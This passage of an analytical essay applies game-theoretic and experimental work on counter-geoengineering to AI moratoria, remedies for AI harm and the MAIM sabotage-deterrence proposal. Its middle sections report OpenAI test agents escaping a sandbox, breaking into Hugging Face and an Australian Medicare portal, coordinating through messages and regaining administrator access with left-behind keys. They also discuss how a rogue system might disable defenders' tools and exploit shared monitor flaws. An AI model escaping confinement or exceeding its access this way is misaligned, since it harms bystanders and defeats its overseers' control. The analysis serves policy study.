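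For the first pair, the countermeasure makes both countries worse off. B brings the level closer to its ideal, but A raises its own effort in response, so B spends more than the improvement is worth. B would be better off if the technology didn't exist. Heyen and colleagues find that a clash always leaves A worse off than acting alone, and that it leaves B worse off too whenever the ratio of benefits to costs is above about 1.6, as it is in this example, where the ratio is 2.

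The threat does not produce a moratorium for this pair either. A wants cooling enough to prefer a loss of 15.4 in a clash to a loss of 18 with no cooling. Both would accept joint deployment, but they would have done so without the threat, because it is also better than letting A act alone.

For the second pair, the threat makes A willing to accept a moratorium. Without a countermeasure, A loses 0.7 by acting alone and 2 under a moratorium, so it has no reason to agree to one. When a countermeasure is available, the alternative to a moratorium is a clash in which A loses 6. The two countries' preferences are equal and opposite, so the moratorium is also the best joint outcome.

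Heyen and colleagues assume that A and B would keep to the moratorium after signing it, but A could cut its loss from 2 to 0.7 by cooling secretly. If B noticed and a clash followed, A would lose 4 more in each period than under the moratorium. A would then gain from cheating only if it went unnoticed for about three times as long as the clash lasted. B's ability to respond therefore supports the agreement, provided that B can see what A is doing.

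Openness would also make a clash less wasteful. If A in the first pair had to commit publicly to a level of cooling before B responded, it would expect any extra cooling to provoke extra warming, so it would choose 2.9 instead of 6.4. The losses would fall from 15.4 and 4.9 to 11.6 and 0.6. But A would still cool the planet, so responding second gives B less than a full veto when A can choose how much to cool.

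### When the threat does good

Whether counter-geoengineering helps depends on how much the two countries differ in the cooling they want. Heyen and colleagues base their estimates on two countries, each with an economy the size of America's, that on average want 2.1°C of cooling. They put the ratio of benefits to costs at about 2.15. With these values, the formulas in their appendix give roughly the following results.

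| Distance of each country's ideal from the average | Without a countermeasure | With a countermeasure | Effect on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4°C | Both cool | Both cool | None |
| 0.4 to 0.9°C | A cools alone | Clash | Worse |
| 1.0 to 1.8°C | Joint deployment | Joint deployment | None |
| 1.8 to 2.0°C | Joint deployment | Moratorium | Worse |
| 2.0 to 2.9°C | A cools alone | Moratorium | Worse |
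| Above 2.9°C | A cools alone | Moratorium | Better |

A small disagreement can thus be more dangerous than a larger one. When the disagreement is between 0.4 and 0.9°C, B refuses joint deployment even though the alternative is a clash. B does so because the clash would be fairly mild, A would bear most of the cost, and the resulting temperature would be close to B's ideal. When the disagreement is wider, a clash would be so expensive that both prefer a treaty.

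But the countries may settle on the worse treaty. In the last two rows both treaties are stable, and A prefers joint deployment while B prefers a moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries then adopt the moratorium, because doing nothing is the natural default. A moratorium leaves the planet warmer than the two countries want on average, so it improves on A acting alone only when A would cool far too much. If the countries chose joint deployment instead, the countermeasure would be beneficial in both rows, and Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict would be much more favourable. The model does not explain how the countries would settle the dispute, so its mostly unfavourable results for wide disagreements deserve less weight than its finding that the threat gets A to negotiate.

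Cheaper intervention makes a clash more destructive, but also less likely if the countries can negotiate. If effort were five times cheaper in the illustrative game, the two countries that want 6 and 1 would use so much more of it that their losses in a clash would rise to about 39 and 30. A would then prefer even a moratorium to a clash. If the countries can't negotiate, cheaper intervention only leaves them worse off.

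These results assume that warming costs as much as cooling. When Heyen and colleagues vary this, joint deployment has the best prospects if warming costs about five times as much as cooling, and a moratorium has the best prospects if it costs about a fifth as much. Having a very expensive countermeasure is almost the same as having none, so Russia's threat might achieve little if it could warm the planet only by giving up a large part of its gas revenue.

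Adding more countries does not change the main pattern. With seven countries, one of which wants much more cooling than the other six, the threat of counter-deployment again makes the free-driver willing to accept a moratorium. It also makes partial coalitions stable over a wider range of disagreement. With five or more countries, a clash can occasionally be better overall than leaving the free-driver alone, because its excess cooling harms so many others.

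### Testing the clash with students

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested these ideas on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two that had to agree how much to "produce", and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team received 150 tokens a round, paid 4 for each unit of effort and lost 10 for each unit by which the group's total production missed the team's ideal. After ten rounds in groups of two teams, they played fifteen rounds in groups of six teams, where two teams had an ideal total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. Everyone knew these figures. Teams could add to the total in every session, and in half the sessions they could also subtract from it.

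Free-driving appeared almost exactly as the theory predicts. When teams could add to the total but not reduce it, the average total in the groups of six was 9.8, close to the 10 that the keenest teams wanted, and those teams contributed 86% of it. The best total for the group would have been 6, and earnings were 82% of what they would have been at that level.

The ability to subtract brought the average total down to 5.97, close to the ideal of 6, but overall earnings fell to 34% of the best possible figure. Theory had predicted 67%, assuming that teams at the two extremes would waste effort pushing against each other as hard as the rules allowed. They pushed less hard than that, and more of the loss came from instability. The total was exactly 6 only 4.4% of the time, while it was 0 or below about 23% of the time and 15 or above about 16%.

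Abatayo and colleagues suggest that some teams held back to avoid an escalation, which left the others guessing how much they needed to offset. When teams could only add, those that wanted 2 could do nothing useful whatever the others did, but once subtraction was possible, everyone's best choice depended on everyone else's. The swings shrank as teams gained experience but never disappeared. They were much smaller when only two teams played.

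| Team's ideal total | Average earnings per round when teams could only add | Average earnings per round when they could also subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

The countermeasure hurt even the teams it might have protected. Those that wanted 2 lost more than half their earnings. Those in the middle should have gained, since the predicted total was exactly what they wanted, but they lost too. Inequality also rose, and the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, reached 0.31 instead of the predicted 0.25.

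These results come from twelve groups of students playing for about 20 euros each, so the percentages should not be applied to governments. CMCC's *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes* compares such experiments to wind tunnels, which reveal flaws in an aircraft before anyone flies it. Teams also could not talk to each other or sign a treaty, the options that matter most in Heyen and colleagues' model, so the experiment tested what a clash is like but not whether the fear of one leads to an agreement. It does suggest that a clash among several countries would be worse than the models assume, which ought to make an agreement more attractive to anyone who foresaw it.

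Paying the free-driver to stop is an alternative to threatening it. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a version of the game without subtraction. If one team wants a total of 10 and the other wants 2, reducing the total from 10 to 2 costs the first team 48 tokens and gains the second 80, so any payment between 48 and 80 tokens leaves both better off. Yet even when the rules limited offers to a few sensible options, such payments took place only 48% of the time between two teams and 28% of the time among six. Many offers were too low, and teams rejected some that were high enough.

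### How far the results apply to AI

Some uses of AI create a similar situation. One actor can deploy something that affects everyone, others may be able to counter it, and the first actor's willingness to negotiate depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. As with geoengineering, a countermeasure could make a pause acceptable to an actor that would otherwise refuse it, or could start a damaging contest between the two sides.

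Whether a moratorium on an AI capability would be good depends on how much of that capability the world should have, as with cooling in the table of welfare effects. Countries in Heyen and colleagues' model want some cooling on average, so a moratorium usually forgoes useful cooling. People who think nobody should build superintelligence yet would set the best level at zero, as it is for the countries that want 2 and −2. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases would see a moratorium as a loss, even if it prevented a clash.

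But the global temperature is a single quantity that anyone can measure, and warming offsets cooling. AI has no comparable measure, and the countermeasure to a dangerous system might be another powerful system. In the first clash above, efforts of 6.4 and −3.6 leave a level of 2.8, but if both added to the danger, the total would be 10. Heyen and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem in geoengineering, where the particles that each side releases might harm people's health even though their effects on temperature cancel out.

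Geoengineering is also slow and largely reversible. Parker and colleagues point out that a single flight would have no detectable effect on the climate, so governments could negotiate for months or years while deployment and counter-deployment were both under way. By contrast, a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and cannot recall them. Some AI harms may be reversible, but a country can counteract another's deployment only if it can respond before the damage is permanent.

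The models also assume that each country knows what the other wants. This is optimistic even for the climate, though a government could at least estimate how one degree of cooling would affect a rival's harvests. Governments disagree about what AI will do, and may not know what level of it they themselves would prefer. Even the students in Bologna, who knew everyone's preferences exactly, failed to settle on a stable total.

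Perhaps the biggest difference from AI is that, as in Weitzman's model, nobody gains anything by being first. Suppose that A, the country wanting 2, also gained a lasting advantage from deploying first that B's countermeasure could not take away. A clash leaves A 4 worse off than a moratorium, so A would choose the clash if the advantage were worth more than 4. B would then have reason to seek the same advantage instead of just cancelling what A had done.

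## Whether counter-deployment can undo harm from AI

Harm from AI has no simple opposite, unlike cooling, which warming can offset. People use the word "remedy" for four different responses to such harm. The developer can withdraw a system by shutting it down. Defenders can neutralise it by taking away its ability to act, for example by cutting off its network access. They can offset its effects by making its targets harder to damage, as a software patch or a vaccine does. Or they can repair the damage, for example by restoring files from backups. Neutralising and offsetting count as counter-deployment when defenders use another capability to do them.

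These four responses require different information. Withdrawing a system requires knowing whose it is, but a company can patch its software without knowing who attacked it. All four depend on somebody noticing the harm, which can take months.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm builds up evenly over a year, and that a response begins after 30 days and prevents 90% of the harm still to come. About 8% of the harm occurs before the response and another 9% occurs despite it, so about 17% still occurs. If half the harm comes in the first 30 days, 55% still occurs. Repair may reduce these figures, but it can't undo losses such as deaths or leaked secrets.

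### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. It had switched off their usual safeguards and was running them on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. On 8 July, agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of answers to their test, and ran their first commands on its servers on 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

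Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, because an AI system that sorts through its security records flagged the unusual activity. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But the company still didn't know which model had attacked it.

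OpenAI did not yet know of its role when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about other activity on OpenAI's network led it to investigate. On 20 July, the two companies compared their evidence and found the same stolen credentials, the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Attribution therefore came nine days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and a week after the attack ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who also say that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat.

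By then, withdrawing the models could not have limited this attack, though it may have prevented another. Some of the damage was also permanent. The agents had downloaded four private collections of code and posted some private data publicly. Hugging Face could replace the stolen keys, but it couldn't make the copied data private again.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and knocked it offline. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company removed the compromised installation, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents escaped through a different flaw the next day.

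Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to act on several warnings. Most of the evidence on this comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

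### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Emails and texts that a minister later released to parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

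OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began checking the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the site offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 of those days to find and record the incident and 29 more to report it, while the agency's response took five. If a harm would otherwise last a year, and a response starting after 88 days removed 90% of what remained, about 32% of the total harm would still occur, instead of 17%.

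The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Services Australia rated the incident "low impact". But OpenAI first said in an email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, and its statement of 28 September then listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A government deciding how to respond in the first few days would have had incorrect information.

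Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A criminal using a similar model would not have sent an email disclosing it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

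Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but now thinks it is better to share partial information. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. It is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A direct incident channel between governments could speed up warnings, but only after the developer had found something to report.

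### Patching software before an attack

The prospects for a remedy differ greatly between kinds of harm. The table gives a rough judgement for four of them.

| Harm | Detecting it | Tracing its source | Stopping it | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Often possible, sometimes months late | Possible if someone has the developer's records | Usually possible once defenders know the flaw | Possible for damaged systems but not for leaked data |
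| Help with biological weapons | Perhaps only when people fall ill | Difficult | Slow | Impossible for deaths |
| Misuse of published weights | Difficult if the user runs the model privately | Difficult | Possible for one user at a time | Impossible to recall every copy |
| System outside its developer's control | Uncertain if it hides | Possible from traces it leaves | Requires reaching every copy | Depends on what it has done |

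Counter-deployment has the best prospects against cyberattacks, because the skills attackers use to find flaws in software also help its owners find them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies on defenders getting a capable model first, so that they can fix flaws before attackers know about them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that approved defenders can use its general models without the usual screening of security requests, or apply for specialised models that refuse less. In OpenAI's own test, its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced requests, such as building a working attack from several flaws, while its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 2% even without the screening.

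Hugging Face's experience shows why defenders want this access. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, instead. Many other defenders have met the same refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready before an attack, but does not consider its experience an argument against safeguards.

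After a model finds a flaw, however, developers still have to fix it and users have to install the patch. Google has fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in Chrome. But the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges, and in August OpenAI was still working with others to fix them. Suppose developers start with 400 flaws and fix 50 a month. If attackers got a similar model after six months, 100 flaws would remain for them to find, compared with 250 if they got one after three months.

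Giving defenders early access also creates some danger. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing a model's safeguards adds to the risk that people will misuse it or that it will act in ways nobody intended. The company checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires individuals to use hardware security keys. These precautions are sensible, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had reduced safeguards for a defensive purpose, because OpenAI was testing them to decide what protections they needed.

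### Biological weapons and published weights

Suppose a model helps someone make a dangerous virus. If the developer notices the conversation, it can close the account and alert the police, but it can't take back what the person has learned. If the developer doesn't notice, the first sign may be an outbreak, which doctors could mistake for a natural one. Shutting down the model at that point would keep it from helping others but wouldn't stop the virus.

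AI might also help to design a vaccine, but design is not usually the slowest step. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, yet American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Better masks, ventilation and disease monitoring could offset some of the danger if governments put them in place before an outbreak. If a defensive model were first used after an outbreak, any vaccine it helped to design would still face the usual delays in factories and clinics.

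Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and neutralising the model would mean finding every computer that runs it. The remaining option is to offset its effects by protecting what it could help someone attack.

Private copies also make attacks harder to attribute. On 16 July, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a model with published weights. OpenAI could eventually answer the question because the agents had run on its computers and left records. If a criminal had run a published model on private machines, no developer would have had such records.

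The open-weight lag, the time it takes for published models to catch up with the leading closed ones, determines how long defenders have to prepare, unless attackers steal a closed model first. The lag can be very short for some abilities, as it was for gpt-oss-120b on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that by July 2026 published models were good enough for some serious security work, though analysing an attack is easier than carrying one out. A single figure for the lag can mislead, because a dangerous ability may spread much sooner than general ability.

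Published weights also have benefits. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run on its own machines, partly to keep the stolen credentials in its records inside the company. A worldwide ban on publishing weights would have denied it that option, unless commercial developers had offered something like Daybreak in time.

### Containing a system outside its developer's control

Some people expect defensive AI to contain even a rogue system, one that acts against its developer's wishes and that the developer can no longer simply switch off. Defenders would start with large advantages, since they own most of the world's computers and could run many more copies of their AI. They would also have legal access to networks and could ask engineers, police and governments for help, while a rogue system would have to find computing power without being noticed by any of them. Defenders could search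 for flaws in advance, and a single careless action might reveal the rogue system.

Events at Hugging Face give this argument some support. An AI system detected the attack, and others helped the company understand it quickly. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, part of the problem was that OpenAI hadn't switched those safeguards on.

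But OpenAI ended the episode by shutting down computers it controlled. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff deleted machines and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and closed 311 places where the agents had exchanged messages. By 23 July, OpenAI thought it had shut down every task using the family of models involved. Six days later it shut down another version it had missed. Finding every copy would be much harder if a system had spread to other people's computers.

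Defenders would then have to act quickly. Suppose a rogue system doubles its number of copies every week, so that one copy becomes about 20 in 30 days. If defenders remove 90% of those, the remaining two become 20 again in a little over three weeks. Defenders would have to remove nearly all the copies at once, or keep removing them faster than they multiply. The agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to extend their access from one machine to several clusters, so a defence that waits for a human to approve each step may be too slow.

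Another danger is that defensive systems allowed to act without approval could attack the wrong targets. OpenAI's agents had routed some of their work through an outside user's account and a program that another customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. An automatic counterattack before 20 July could easily have hit these bystanders and left the agents running.

A rogue system that expected defenders to shut it down would also have reason to disable their tools first, or to stay hidden until it could do so. The July agents don't seem to have had such a plan, and were apparently just trying to complete their tests. But on 19 July some of them gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own network, including access to services that store passwords and manage identities. A system that wanted to stop its developer from responding could start with those services.

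The defending system may also have the same flaws as the one it is supposed to contain. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, and may use one model to help train or monitor another. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of each system's misses come from a shared flaw, about 5% get past both, and a capable attacker might learn to use that flaw every time.

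OpenAI attributes most of the July attack to an experimental model, but the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards, joined the agents' message board and reproduced one of the attacks. This shows that using a second model doesn't guarantee that one of them will object. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed as a guard, because OpenAI had not asked it to guard anything.

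Shutting down one system may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents based on a different experimental model found a secret key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI needed to remove both the earlier agents and what they had left behind. A rogue system could leave keys and code like these deliberately.

### How an expected remedy encourages deployment

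Expecting counter-deployment to remedy harm can make AI developers less careful, whether or not it would work. Economists call this effect moral hazard. It also occurs with insurance, where people sometimes take less care because somebody else will pay for part of any loss.

Suppose a deployment would bring a benefit of 20, with a 20% chance of causing harm worth 150. The expected harm is 30, so a developer that counted all of it would not deploy. If the developer believes that defenders could remove 80% of the harm, it expects only 6 in harm and deploys. If the defence removes just 20%, the expected harm is 24, and the deployment leaves the world worse off by 4 on average. Without any defence, the world would have been better off, because the developer would not have deployed.

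The unilateralist's curse applies here too. In this example, deployment looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks the defence will remove more than a third of the harm. Suppose it would actually remove 20%, and developers' estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single developer has a 9% chance of being optimistic enough to deploy. With five developers, the chance that at least one is optimistic enough is 38%.

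A partial remedy can undermine a pause even when everyone judges the remedy correctly. In the earlier example from the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can each expect 60 if both hold back, and racing alone gains a country 16 before the shared cost. With a shared cost of 20, this is a trust game, so a pause is possible. If a new defence reduces the shared cost to 15, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries then race and get 45 each, or 40 each if the defence fails.

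If the two countries were going to race anyway, the same defence would raise their payoff from 40 to 45. Its value therefore depends on whether they had a realistic chance of pausing. In this model, even a defence that removed 90% of the harm would leave two racing countries slightly worse off than two that trusted each other to hold back. This result leaves out any benefits of faster progress that both countries share. A defence against criminals or accidents would also be useful during a pause.

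Moral hazard is a reason to judge remedies by tests rather than promises. A developer that relies on patches, for example, could show how many known flaws remain unpatched and how soon users install the fixes. It could also pay for the defence. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, and Australia set up a task force to investigate the breaches there. A developer that ignores such costs will deploy too readily even if the remedy works as it expects.

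OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July may be a small example. The company had blocked the flaws it knew about and apparently thought this was enough. A longer halt would have delayed its research, while much of the harm from resuming too soon fell on Hugging Face.

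## Whether the threat of sabotage deters a rival AI project

A state that doubts it could undo a rival's deployment has reason to act before the rival finishes the system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers would do so by sabotaging any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state can foresee the sabotage, so ideally none makes the bid.

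The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival had a superintelligence.

### Why states might sabotage each other

According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), states would fear a rival that alone had superhuman AI scientists, because it could develop weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps including some that would neutralise other states' nuclear arsenals. Promises to use this power peacefully would do little to reassure them. Russia, for example, would be unlikely to trust such a promise from America.

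They think such a lead would most likely come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and could set off an intelligence explosion. A rival that had been a few months behind might then never catch up, and the danger of losing control gives even the leader's allies a reason to object.

Rivals would escalate in steps, first spying on the project, then sabotaging it covertly, then launching open cyberattacks, then physically attacking its data centres. The most severe step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives those running the project several chances to back down and lets the rivals find out whether milder measures are enough.

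Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep sabotage from escalating into a general war. States would discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what each one was doing, so that nobody attacked one that only ran a consumer chatbot. They would also avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, because a state that cannot sabotage a threatening project has only more violent options left.

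### A prediction and a recommendation

At first it was unclear whether MAIM was a forecast of what states will do or advice on what they should do. Wildeford and Delaney complain of this ambiguity in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but assess MAIM only as a forecast. A commenter defending the MAIM paper replied below their essay that MAIM is both. The forecast is that states will have good reason to watch and cripple rival projects, and can already do so because these projects need vast concentrations of computers. The advice is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if it starts to disappear, for example because developers learn to train models on scattered computers or governments move their projects underground.

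Wildeford and Delaney argue that the forecast requires China to prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer slower AI development to war with China. If both sides know that these preferences hold, the United States gives way and neither side races. But China would have no reason to risk war if it didn't expect to be dominated, and they give several reasons it might not expect this. Progress could stay gradual, with China about six months behind, as it was when they wrote. China could steal the leading model. It could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against any attacker. The comment replies that a gap of a few months could become a huge gap in capability if a recursion sped up progress. It also describes stealing a model as a mild form of sabotage, since theft would close the gap.

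If states are so strongly motivated, one might expect to see more threats and sabotage already. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, asks why none have been observed beyond export controls. States may be keeping their sabotage secret, may think superintelligence is still too far away, or may not believe in it at all. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. This is a good reason to expect spying and preparation, but a weaker reason to expect a president to approve an attack.

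### Denial and punishment

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which is the threat to make a project fail. A country's threat to cancel out its neighbour's geoengineering works the same way. Deterrence by punishment is the threat of harm, such as sanctions or attacks on unrelated targets, that would outweigh the gains even if the project succeeded.

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, that trying to build it costs 5, and that not trying is worth 0. If sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, trying is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5. The threat of sabotage alone then deters the state only if *s* is above 95%. If sabotage works 60% of the time, trying is still worth 35, so the state's rivals would have to add an expected punishment of more than 35 to deter it.

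These figures assume that nobody else gets superintelligence if the state doesn't try. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to build it whenever this state fails or holds back, and that the state values that outcome at −100. Holding back is then worth −100, while trying with a 60% chance of sabotage is worth 40 − 60 − 5, or −25, so the punishment now has to exceed 75. A state can therefore deter its rival with a much smaller punishment if it also stops its own project and the rival believes it has.

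Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related criticism from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its programme as it would to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

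Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out another advantage of mutual deterrence, that it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. But slowing a rival is a more modest aim than the original one of keeping any state from making the attempt.

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work by Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, the stated act that triggers a response.
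2. Others can tell when the target crosses it.
3. They can communicate clearly where it is.
4. The target believes they are able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes they are willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI illustrates the terms with American efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the red line is clear. It is the start of a large attack, which China could hardly launch without others noticing.

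### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks has suggested a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research, as a red line. He expects a recursion to last for months and to be noticeable. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could respond. The same systems can write ordinary software one day and design their successors the next, so there may be little warning. Some people think the whole process could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

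The disagreement about speed matters because a faster recursion gives spies less time to notice it. Suppose that spies have an even chance each month of noticing a recursion, and that a response takes another month to prepare. If the recursion lasts six months, the spies have five chances to notice it in time and miss it 3% of the time. If it lasts two months, they have one chance and miss it half the time. If it lasts one month, it will be over before anyone can respond.

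A project can become dangerous before it is fully automated. AI systems can take over research bit by bit, which Wildeford and Delaney compare to slicing a salami. Suppose a state would suffer 20 units of harm from carrying out sabotage and 5 from each slice of its rival's progress. No single slice is worth a response, but ten slices do 50 units of harm. A far-sighted state would respond to the trend rather than to the latest slice, but it would then have to persuade its public and allies that a small, apparently ordinary advance justified an attack.

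Moving the red line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible brings other difficulties. MIRI points out that companies can get better at automating research without aiming to, because a model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and can make it considerably more capable after training. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities, alongside fully autonomous research. If the ability to carry out such cyberattacks were a red line, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, would arguably have crossed it, but no government is known to have sabotaged OpenAI in response.

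Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws often forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it, and people mostly manage to obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but think that regular talks between governments could gradually make an unclear line clearer. If talks failed, a first act of mild sabotage would show the target that it had gone too far.

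The power grid is a favourable example, though, because a country has no everyday reason to come close to blacking out American cities and can keep well away from the line wherever it is. AI companies approach the line in the ordinary course of business, because they are trying to build models that do more of their research. A vague line might make them stop early, but it could equally lead each government to assume that its own companies haven't crossed it. If governments disagreed, nobody could settle the matter as courts settle disputes about what is reasonable.

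### Seeing a rival's progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts most of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough to practise it. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data also matter and are much harder to see. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models.

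The development of advanced models was also spread across at least a dozen American companies when Arnold wrote, several of them working at more than one site. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American companies have poor security and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although the models that Chinese companies publish reveal something about their capabilities. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who steals a model to assess its capabilities has also obtained the model itself. Each side would want to appear less advanced than it was, and might spread false information to do so.

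Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or that it might miss a real bid. Suppose that 5% of large projects are real bids, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If a state attacked every project it flagged, about two thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, only about one in six would.

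Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor observation makes conflict more likely, but they see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence rather than of MAIM in particular. They argue that frightened states would be tempted to attack on weak evidence even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least calls for more transparency. This is a reasonable defence of the recommendation, but in making it they concede much of Arnold's point about the forecast, since states that can't tell harmless projects from dangerous ones won't settle into stable deterrence on their own. An explicit threat could even make observation harder, because a government that expects sabotage has more reason to hide its companies' work.

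### Using threats to win inspections

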